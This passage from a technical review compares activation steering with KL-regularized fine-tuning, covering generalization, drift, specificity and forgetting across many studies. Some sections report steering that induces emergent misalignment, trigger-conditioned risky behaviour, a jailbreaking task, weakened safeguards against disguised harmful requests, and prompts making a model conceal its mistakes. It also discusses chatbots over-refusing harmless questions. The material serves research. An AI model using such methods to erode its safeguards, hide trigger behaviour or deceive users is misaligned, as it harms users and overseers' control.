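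The KL penalty works better on training prompts where the behavior doesn't matter. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the exponential tilt for that prompt is the base model. A developer can therefore preserve the base model's behavior on some kinds of prompts, but only by including similar prompts in training.

A fixed steering vector adds the same s·v to the activations whether the prompt is a recipe request or a false claim. The KL divergence varies between prompts, but nothing keeps it small when the target behavior is irrelevant. However, adding the vector just before the logits does limit the KL divergence on every input. Let R be the difference between the vector's largest and smallest effects on any logit. The variance of the logit shift can't exceed R²/4, so by the integral formula given earlier, the KL divergence per token can't exceed R²/8. If the vector moves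 every logit by at most 1, up or down, R is at most 2 and the limit is 0.5 nats per token. Vectors added at earlier layers have no such simple limit, and the training objective doesn't set one for fine-tuned weights.

A fixed steering vector should change the output on both relevant and irrelevant prompts. KL-regularized fine-tuning should keep the model close to the base model on prompts like those used to compute the penalty, but the model could drift a little or a lot on other prompts.

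### Drift outside the penalized prompts

Training on some prompts changes a model's output on others. *MCPO* (2026) studied this in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Prompts the model has already mastered give no learning signal, but updates from other prompts substantially changed its output on the mastered ones. The method adds a KL penalty on only the mastered prompts, and measures divergence from the model before the latest update, not from the base model.

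A developer can also apply the KL penalty to ordinary conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used supervised training to teach Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change if a prompt were different, and added a KL penalty on WildChat, a collection of general conversations. In this preliminary experiment, the model's behavior on ordinary prompts remained essentially unchanged. The experiment had no reward, but the penalty should protect ordinary prompts in the same way in training that uses one.

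A low KL divergence on one task is weak evidence of low divergence on others. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model with DPO and measured its KL divergence on the reference answers for an extraction task. The divergence leveled off at about 0.08 nats per token, but according to the paper, drift on other tasks may be larger.

A stronger penalty can reduce unwanted changes, but it also limits the wanted ones. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait isn't visible in them. The researchers added KL penalties of different weights to supervised fine-tuning on such outputs.

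| Weight of the KL penalty | Misaligned responses | Accuracy on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

Penalizing only drift in the trait's direction reduced misaligned responses to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. The KL penalty was less efficient because it restrains every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the trait.

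### New prompts from the same source

The easiest test of generalization uses new prompts from the same dataset as the training examples. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (April 2026) did this for 11 tasks, including step-by-step mathematics, translation and making text more positive. The prompts didn't state the task, so the intervention had to supply it.

For each task, the researchers trained a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-1 ReFT on 10 example completions, with no KL penalty. The steering methods used the same 10 examples to set the strength, plus 50 to 200 labeled prompts to find a direction. One of them applied a single fixed strength. The other, contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), learned a vector c and a constant b at each layer and changed the activation a to

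a + (c·a + b) · v,

so that the strength depends on the input. The researchers then tested each method on 50 held-out prompts per task. The averages below leave out a jailbreaking task on which only the steering methods succeeded.

| Model | Fixed-strength steering | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
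| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% |

Fixed-strength steering scored 3 to 15 points below LoRA on all four models. CLAS did better than LoRA on three of them, but its edit varies with the input, as LoRA's does. These results are therefore better evidence for input-dependent edits than for steering in general. CLAS averaged 72.4% over all 11 tasks on Qwen2.5-7B even with a random direction at each layer, while fixed-strength steering along a well-chosen direction averaged 65.1%.

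A fixed strength worked well when a task needed a similar change in every context. Averaged over the four models, it scored 86% on positive sentiment, compared with 87.5% for CLAS, and 95% on refusing toxic requests, compared with 94.5%. On step-by-step mathematics, it scored 42%, while CLAS scored 76%. This fits the earlier least-squares result, in which one vector works well only if different contexts need similar shifts. Adding the gate from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues to the fixed vector changed the average by less than 3 points on each model. A gate may be more useful for avoiding effects on irrelevant prompts than for improving results on relevant ones.

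The researchers also steered models toward one task and tested them on all the others. The severe drops in accuracy came from LoRA and ReFT. Fixed-strength steering, which applies the same vector on every prompt, was among the least damaging methods when the target was refusing toxic requests or complying with harmful ones. Fine-tuning without a constraint on other prompts can therefore do more damage than a constant shift. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts might have prevented this damage, but the researchers didn't test one. General instruction following hardly suffered in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage to narrower tasks.

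Steering looked much worse on an older benchmark. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. They used 500 concepts with 144 training examples each. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

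| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a low-rank edit to activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 |

Answers steered with difference-in-means vectors scored 0.239 on average. Since an answer can't score between 0 and 1, at least three-quarters of them scored zero. All the fine-tuning was supervised, with no KL penalty.

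The ranking depends partly on how researchers choose the directions. Wu and colleagues also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and these averaged only 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labeled data to select the features and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark.

### From answer letters to open-ended answers

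Changing the answer format is a harder test. In the best-known comparison, which dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, Panickssery and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to build a sycophancy vector for a Llama 2 chat model from multiple-choice questions. They compared it with fine-tuning a single layer on the same questions. The fine-tuning was supervised training on the answer letters, with no KL penalty, and the fine-tuned models chose the intended letter on more than 95% of held-out questions. The researchers then used Claude 2 to judge how often each model's open-ended answers were sycophantic.

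| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned toward sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The steering vector increased sycophancy in open-ended answers more than fine-tuning did. It added 14 points, while fine-tuning added 4.5 despite nearly perfect results on the multiple-choice letters. Using both added 24.5 points, so steering contributed something that fine-tuning had not.

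In the dispute over reducing sycophancy, critics pointed out that fine-tuning alone cut it from 8% to 2%, and that also subtracting the vector left it at 2%. Supporters replied that both methods had already brought it close to zero, leaving no room for a further reduction. They are right that this result doesn't refute their claim, but it doesn't support it either. Settling the question would have required testing on prompts where fine-tuning left more sycophancy to remove.

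The fine-tuning baseline was also weak. Once a model is almost certain of the right letter, it learns almost nothing more from supervised training on that letter, but contrastive activation addition can still use the difference between the two activations. One suggestion in the discussion was to use DPO on the same pairs, which would have been closer to KL-regularized fine-tuning.

### Changed instructions, new questions and other models

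In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of vector on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. They measured how much the logit of the intended answer rose relative to that of the alternative as steering strength increased. They then repeated the measurement with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior.

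Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked with the added instructions too, although the effect was smaller on average. The rank correlation between the effects in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the instructions changed the unsteered model's behavior more, but this relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). It is still a concern because developers often want to steer a model toward something it wouldn't normally do.

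Steering also failed on some of the original prompts, which the averages did not show. In several datasets, it moved almost half of the answers the wrong way. The effect often depended on whether the intended answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these in the training data.

A developer can look for some of this unreliability before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work better when the differences within pairs of activations point in similar directions, and when activations for the two behaviors are clearly separated. But a vector that passes these checks on its training data may still fail on other prompts.

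A vector can do poorly on new prompts because those prompts are hard to steer on, whichever dataset it was built from. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge, in their written reasoning, cues in the prompt about the answer. The results depended more on the dataset the researchers applied a vector to than on the one they built it from. With Qwen-3.5 9B, steering was consistently effective only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but vectors built from any of the datasets worked there.

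In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) report the clearest failure on new questions. They built vectors for nine behaviors, such as honesty and power-seeking, in Llama 3 8B and 70B. Moderate steering changed the answers as intended on held-out multiple-choice questions from the same source, but steering had no obvious effect on either model on 540 more realistic questions written by another language model. Half of these questions asked for a choice between two options, and half were open-ended.

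Hao and colleagues averaged the results over all nine behaviors, which could have hidden a few successes. They also used a language model as the judge without checking its judgments against people's. Still, their vectors failed even on the new questions that asked for a choice, while Panickssery and colleagues' vector worked on open-ended answers to questions from the same source as those used to build it. New questions may therefore be a bigger obstacle than a new answer format, although the two studies used different models and behaviors. The anti-cheating vectors described earlier did carry over from code to written requests after the researchers adjusted the strength.

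Hao and colleagues also tested the prediction that a vector acts whether or not it is relevant. They measured how much less likely Llama 3 8B was to write the unsteered model's answers when steered. The average drop in log probability over many answers estimates KL(p0 ‖ p). Even at a steering strength of 1, these answers became less likely for almost every combination of vector and topic.

Steering results may not carry over to other models either. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods, none of them contrastive activation addition, on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, function vectors, averages the output of each selected attention head over prompts with worked examples, then adds the sum of these averages to the activations for a prompt without examples. Another, task vectors, takes an activation from a prompt with worked examples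 and uses it to replace one in a prompt without them. The tasks were simple, such as giving a country's capital or translating a word. The table shows how often each method reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% of that accuracy | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of cases | 20% of cases |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
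| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The third method, DoLa, compares token probabilities at different layers to make answers more factual. It improved Llama 1 noticeably but did little for most newer models, and it lowered one truthfulness score for Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. These results show that steering needs to be tested on each model. Da Silva and colleagues did not fine-tune any models for comparison, so they could not tell whether training is more reliable.

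### When fine-tuning learns a steering vector

Steering and fine-tuning sometimes generalize in the same way because fine-tuning has, in effect, learned a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues found this in Gemma 3 12B (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025). They studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from fine-tuning to answer questions unlike the training examples. In one task, they trained the model on distances and directions between "City 12345" and known cities, then asked it for the real name of City 12345 and other facts about it. In another, they trained the model to pick risky options, then asked it whether it was a risk-taker.

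The researchers trained a LoRA at one layer, using supervised examples and no KL penalty. They then examined the vectors it added to the activations for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all these vectors lay along a single line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or −1. When they replaced the LoRA with a constant vector extracted from it, much of the generalization remained, though the results were more variable.

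Wang and colleagues also trained vectors directly. On the tasks about risk, cities and unnamed mathematical functions, these vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on the unfamiliar questions. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, whereas ordinary steering adds it at every token. They suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as risk-taking and has circuits that use them in many contexts, so either method only needs to find the right direction.

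Both methods also failed the same test. In one task, the model had to behave riskily only when the prompt contained a trigger. With either LoRA or a fixed vector, it learned to do this almost perfectly on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it scored lower than the original model on questions about the trigger. The vector could make the behavior conditional because it changed how the last token attended to earlier ones, including the trigger.

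A steering vector can also reproduce harmful generalization from fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averaged the difference in activations between a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned one. Adding this vector to the activations also induced misalignment in broad domains. If training often finds such a direction, blocking it during training could change how the model generalizes. Concept ablation fine-tuning is based on this idea.

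However, some training has effects that a vector cannot reproduce. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a single vector on 48,000 examples to make a model reproduce the input-output behavior of a small random network. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed when the input numbers were written as words. On those inputs, a model fine-tuned on a teacher's outputs still predicted better than a constant guess. The vector may have failed because a base model has no existing concept for an arbitrary function. Fixed vectors also had trouble copying distant teachers in the distillation experiments described earlier.

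### Reward errors on new prompts

KL-regularized fine-tuning can also fail because the reward is wrong on new prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare two values of the training objective. One is a developer's estimate, which uses the learned reward and a sample of prompts. The other uses the true reward and all the prompts the model will face. They prove that the gap is at most the sum of three errors. The sampling error shrinks as the number of test prompts grows, and the clipping error arises because software often caps extreme log ratios when estimating KL. The remaining error comes from the shift between the reward model's data and the deployed model's prompts and responses. It is at most

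C · √L,

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. The factor C measures how far the new prompts and responses lie from that data, and it is no larger than a factor for prompts times a factor for responses.

Suppose 10% of the reward model's training prompts are medical, but 50% of users' prompts are. Medical prompts are then 5 times as common as before, and other prompts 0.56 times as common. The prompt factor is

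√(0.1 · 5² + 0.9 · 0.56²) ≈ 1.67.

If √L is 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the error is 0.17 even for an unchanged model. A similar calculation gives the response factor. It compares the trained model's probabilities with those that produced the reward model's data, on the prompt where they differ most. If the data came from the earlier base model that succeeds 20% of the time, the tilt at β = 1 has a response factor of 1.12, which raises the limit to 0.19. At β = 0.1, the response factor is 2.24 and the limit is 0.37.

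A KL penalty can therefore help limit the response factor, but it has no effect on the prompt factor. Even the response factor can be large when the average KL divergence is small, because one badly affected prompt or one rare response that has become much more common is enough to raise it.

The theorem assumes that every prompt and response in deployment had some chance of appearing in the reward model's data. For a completely new kind of prompt, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The theorem also requires rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite average log ratio. Nobody can calculate L exactly, because that requires the true reward. The bound for a fixed model depends only on its output probabilities, so it also applies to a steered model and doesn't favor either method.

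### Testing four kinds of prompts

None of these experiments shows how steering and KL-regularized fine-tuning compare on unfamiliar inputs. The equal-KL test outlined earlier could do so if it used four sets of prompts. For a sycophancy intervention built from multiple-choice questions about politics, they could be:

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Same source | New multiple-choice items from the same political collection |
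| New format | Political claims in ordinary conversation, with open-ended answers |
| New domain | Multiple-choice items about medicine |
| Irrelevant | Requests to translate a sentence or fix a program |

The new-format and new-domain sets each change only one thing, so a failure is easier to explain. In every set except the irrelevant one, the user should again be right about half the time.

The comparison should include the base model, a model steered with a fixed vector, and two models fine-tuned with the same reward. One fine-tuned model would have a KL penalty only on the prompts used to train the behavior, while the other would also have it on ordinary conversations. The developer would match the sequence KL of the three changed models on same-source prompts only. They would then keep those settings for all four test sets and repeat the earlier test's measurements on each.

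Many prompts with few responses each usually give a better estimate than a few prompts with many responses each. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between prompts and responses. If processing a new prompt takes c times as much compute as generating one response, the best number of responses per prompt is about c^(2/3), with a minimum of 1. That means one response per prompt when the two take equal compute, and four when a new prompt takes eight times as much.

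| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A method has little effect even on same-source prompts | It has not learned the behavior, or the KL budget is too small |
| It works on same-source prompts but not in the new format | It has learned something about the format, such as the answer letters |
| It works on same-source prompts but not in the new domain | It has learned something specific to politics |
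| The steered model has a high KL on irrelevant prompts | The vector changes the output where it isn't needed, and a gate may help |
| Only the model without a penalty on ordinary conversations has a high KL on irrelevant prompts | The drift comes from the gap in the penalty, and a wider penalty fixes it |
| Steering and fine-tuning succeed and fail on the same sets | Training may have learned something close to a fixed vector |

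If a vector fails in a new domain such as medicine, the developer can build a second vector from medical examples and test it on other medical prompts. Tan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the original vector's effect by the second vector's effect. If the original vector changes the behavior by 5 points and the medical one by 20, the ratio is 25% and the original vector transfers poorly. If both change it by only 5 points, the behavior is hard to steer in that domain, and choosing better training prompts probably won't help.

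If the base model already corrects 98% of the false medical claims in a test set, no method can improve its score by more than 2 points, which was also the problem with the sycophancy comparison from 2023. The developer should therefore run the base model on each set first and find harder prompts wherever its score leaves little room for improvement.

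## Checking for lost abilities and changes in related behavior

An intervention can have its intended effect on every kind of prompt and still damage something else the model does. Stronger interventions usually do more damage, so a developer should compare the damage from two methods when both improve the target behavior by the same amount. If one method cuts sycophancy by 5 points without lowering the mathematics score, and another cuts it by 20 points but lowers the mathematics score by 2, the first may do less damage only because it is weaker.

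### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only the intended behavior. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Its example is over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses to answer harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. Steering is meant to make the chatbot answer them.

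| Kind | What should stay the same | When reducing over-refusal | When reducing sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Solving arithmetic problems | Solving arithmetic problems |
| Control | Behavior closely related to the target | Refusing requests that really are harmful | Agreeing with users who are right |
| Robust | The related behavior, on unfamiliar kinds of prompts | Refusing harmful requests in unusual wording | Agreeing with users who are right, in a different tone or format |

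Control and robust specificity need separate tests. For example, the sycophancy vector built from casual prompts removed much more correct agreement on neutral prompts than on casual ones. But Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 steering methods and benchmarks and found checks of general specificity for eight, control specificity for two and robust specificity for none.

They then tested five ways of finding a steering vector on four open chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They built each vector from 256 examples and used 100 more to choose the strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones. The table gives the results for difference-in-means vectors. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

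| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harder harmless requests from another source | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 43% → 58% | 55% → 48% | 45% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 52% → 86% | 62% → 59% | 19% → 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 64% → 95% | 49% → 50% | 31% → 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 35% → 54% | 29% → 29% | 0% → 0% |

None of the losses on MMLU or GSM8K is statistically significant, though a test of 500 questions can easily miss a real loss of a few points. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K because its answers were in the wrong format, so that test could not have detected a loss for Gemma.

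One method, a vector trained to make compliant answers more likely, seriously damaged Qwen. Its MMLU score fell from 62% to 33% and the perplexity of its text rose from 3.8 to 16.0, while the share of harmless requests it answered rose by only 4 points. Across the methods, the models mostly kept refusing ordinary harmful requests, but steering consistently weakened their safeguards against disguised ones. The study covers a single behavior and includes no fine-tuned models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would have been more specific.

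### Why steering can damage fluency

Each layer of a language model is trained on the activations that ordinary text produces. Steering changes an activation without changing the weights of later layers, so those layers may receive inputs unlike any in their training. Fine-tuning also changes activations, but it can adjust the later layers at the same time.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation. "Non-surjective" means that the function from prompts to activations never reaches the steered values. A model's vocabulary and maximum input length are finite, so it accepts only finitely many prompts, and these produce only isolated points in a continuous space of activations. If prompts could produce only the activations 1, 2 and 3, adding 0.37 to one of them would give a value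 that no prompt produces.

A steered activation might still happen to equal another prompt's activation. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth nonlinear functions, this function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero, so they only need to find one choice of weights that gives a nonzero distance. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors, even though these depend on the same weights, and extends to trained models. A vector chosen to match another prompt's activation exactly will almost surely fail to match it at the next token.

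Researchers tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one gives the right activation. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations but always failed at the first token when the activations were steered.

The theorem applies to tiny edits as well as large ones, and a tiny edit barely changes the text, so the lack of a matching prompt doesn't by itself imply that steered text is bad or explain a loss of fluency. The experiments didn't measure fluency. The theorem also doesn't imply that steered activations lie far from natural ones. When the researchers picked the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths.

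Prompting may also produce similar behavior in a different way. Prompts with many worked examples sometimes had the same effect as steering, although they moved the activations further from the steered ones. But a successful steering experiment alone doesn't show that a user could get the same result with a prompt.

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that unusual activations harm fluency. They steered two models toward and away from six traits, including malice, humor and sycophancy, using persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits. Coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths when they added a trait the model rarely shows than when they subtracted the trait to get more neutral text.

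### Choosing the least disruptive edit

If the damage comes from disturbing other features, a developer can look for the edit that disturbs them least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, call their method for this COAST, a name that an unrelated method also bears. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to length 1. For any other feature with direction f, steering changes the activation's alignment with that feature by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over features gives

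damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

Ideally, Σ would be the average of f fᵀ over all the features that matter, but nobody can list them. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the average of h hᵀ over activations from ordinary text, so a change counts as more damaging along directions where ordinary text produces large activations. COAST fixes the alignment d·x at a chosen value and searches for the x of length 1 that does the least damage. It then rescales x to the activation's original length.

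Suppose an activation has no component along d and a component of 0.71 along each of two other directions. Σ gives these two directions weights of 4 and 1, and the developer wants an alignment of 0.6 with d. Rotating the activation straight toward d shrinks both of the other components to 0.57, so the damage is 4 · 0.14² + 0.14², or about 0.10. COAST would leave about 0.64 in the first direction and 0.48 in the second, which reduces the damage to 0.07.

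On four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition at the same steering success, and it slowed generation by only 0.9–4%. Most of this advantage probably comes from preserving the activation's length, because simple rotation, which also preserves length, did nearly as well. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's accuracy on six small benchmarks ranged from 0.25 points below rotation's to 0.33 points above it, depending on the model. These results give a developer little reason to prefer COAST to rotation, though the theory behind COAST is appealing.

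Nguyen and colleagues also report correlations stronger than −0.9 between the damage formula and accuracy on one model. But each data point was a different steering strength, and stronger steering both increases the calculated damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would correlate strongly with accuracy. Unlike the Fisher matrix in MISVO, Σ doesn't measure how much a direction affects the output.

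### Editing only the tokens that need it

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, reduce damage by leaving some tokens alone. They train a logistic classifier to separate activations from good and bad responses, and use its boundary m as a threshold on the projection q = v·a. They compare plain addition with two selective edits:

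- Target projection moves q to a fixed value t if it is below m.
- Mirror projection changes q to q + 2c(m − q) if it is below m. At c = 1, this reflects q across the boundary.

With s = 3, m = 3, t = 6 and c = 1, the edits do the following:

| Original projection | Addition | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 5.9 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Mirror projection hardly changes a token just below the boundary, whereas target projection moves it all the way to t.

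Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that made it conceal its mistakes or dismiss users' feelings, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. Another language model scored the behavior and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 82 on MMLU.

| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
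|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Bad prompt, addition | 75 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 75 |
| Bad prompt, target projection | 77 | 87 | 66 | 75 | 91 | 78 |
| Bad prompt, mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 79 | 71 | 95 | 82 |

Mirror projection preserved knowledge best, but part of its advantage in the honesty test may come from weaker steering. It raised honesty by 38 points, compared with 51 for addition. A fair comparison would lower the strength of addition until its honesty score matched mirror projection's 62. The compassion result is more convincing, because mirror projection achieved most of the gain with almost no loss on MMLU.

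In the honesty test, the model lost more knowledge with target projection than with addition. This model's activations on neutral text often fell below the honesty boundary, so target projection edited many tokens that needed no correction.

Some damage appeared in longer conversations but not in single answers. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% with addition but stayed stable with mirror projection.

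### Steering three attention heads

Where to steer also matters, because the activation at the end of a layer combines the outputs of all the earlier layers, so a difference-in-means vector computed there can include much that is unrelated to the trait. Izawa and colleagues looked for the attention heads that produce the trait. They first found the attention layer after which the trait's direction stayed nearly constant, then scored each head in that layer by the inner product of its contribution with the trait vector for the layer's whole attention output.

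Three attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B had high scores for all six traits, as did three in Llama-3.1-8B. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Setting the outputs of Qwen's three heads to zero sharply reduced the traits, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

One study compared steering sites by the average trait score achievable while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100, which comes close to measuring the gain in the trait at equal loss of coherence. In the test of making Qwen more humorous, steering three attention heads scored 60.7, while steering the end of a layer scored 17.8. Steering the heads was best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama all involved strengthening undesirable traits. In larger models, such heads appeared in several layers, so they may be harder to find and steer.

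The study also shows that standard benchmarks can miss a collapse in quality. For five of the six traits, MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track coherence, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only at higher strengths. Herbster and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with addition in the honesty test, where MMLU fell by 13 points and coherence by only 5, so knowledge and coherence need separate tests.

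None of these three studies compared its method with KL-regularized fine-tuning. The methods control different parts of the edit, so a developer could combine them, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty preserved performance on six unrelated benchmarks much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

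To compare possible predictors of forgetting, they took a small network that classified images of digits and clothing, trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and then measured how much of its ability to classify clothing it had lost. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each predictor explained.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(p0 ‖ p) | 0.96 |
| KL(p ‖ p0) | 0.93 |
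| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |

For the language models, the R² for KL(p0 ‖ p) was 0.71. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 0.96 figure without noting that it comes from the small network.

The best predictor is KL(p0 ‖ p), which reverses the order used in the training penalty, KL(p ‖ p0). In the 20% example at β = 0.1, the predictor is 6.4 nats and the penalty is 1.6 nats, so a developer can't use the penalty recorded in a training log as a substitute.

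Two further experiments support the idea that the final output distribution matters more than the training algorithm. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

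They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the model learning from its own responses, which are already likely under the base model. They prove that, under idealized conditions with a 0/1 reward, policy-gradient training converges to the always-successful distribution with the smallest KL(p ‖ p0). This distribution is the limit of the exponential tilt as β approaches zero.

Later studies found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 (R² of about 0.27) across models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another. Each of its correlations is based on only six data points, so they are weak evidence either way. Some theoretical work still builds on the link,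 and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent reasoning tasks and found that reinforcement learning also caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting and made the models worse at learning new tasks. They argue that the penalty applies to the wrong prompts, because it limits changes in the model's behavior on the current task, while forgetting comes from changes on earlier tasks.

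They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B · √(KL(old ‖ new) / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards and the KL divergence covers whole responses to the old task's prompts. With a 0/1 reward, a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points, while 0.5 nats guarantees only that the loss is at most 50. Actual losses may be far smaller. The bound also holds for a steered model.

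Luo and colleagues assume that developers may no longer have the old prompts, so their method penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This method reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tested. A developer who still has suitable prompts can include them in the KL penalty.

The two positions are compatible, because KL on the new task can be a useful warning sign when training runs are similar, even if penalizing it doesn't protect old abilities. None of this work tested steering. A fixed vector acts on every prompt, so its KL on the target task could relate quite differently to damage elsewhere than it does in fine-tuning.

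### A checklist for both methods

A developer can apply the same tests to a steered model and a fine-tuned one:

1. Choose a gain in advance, such as 15 points less sycophancy. Adjust the steering strength s, or choose among values of β and saved checkpoints, until each model reaches that gain on calibration prompts.
2. List the related behaviors that should stay the same, such as confirming true claims and admitting uncertainty. Measure them on prompts like those used to build the intervention, then on unfamiliar ones.
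3. Test knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Leave out any test on which the base model already scores near zero or no better than guessing, because it can't reveal a loss.
4. Have people or a language model rate coherence separately from the target behavior. Record response length and repeated phrases, and include conversations of about ten turns.
5. Sample several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ, since a model can lose variety, as the image generators did, while its reward rises.
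6. Collect prompts that use abilities worth keeping. Have the base model write the responses, and measure KL(p0 ‖ p) on them.
7. Run the base model twice with different random seeds to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.
8. Report each loss separately beside the gain, with an uncertainty interval. An average over many abilities can hide a severe loss in one.

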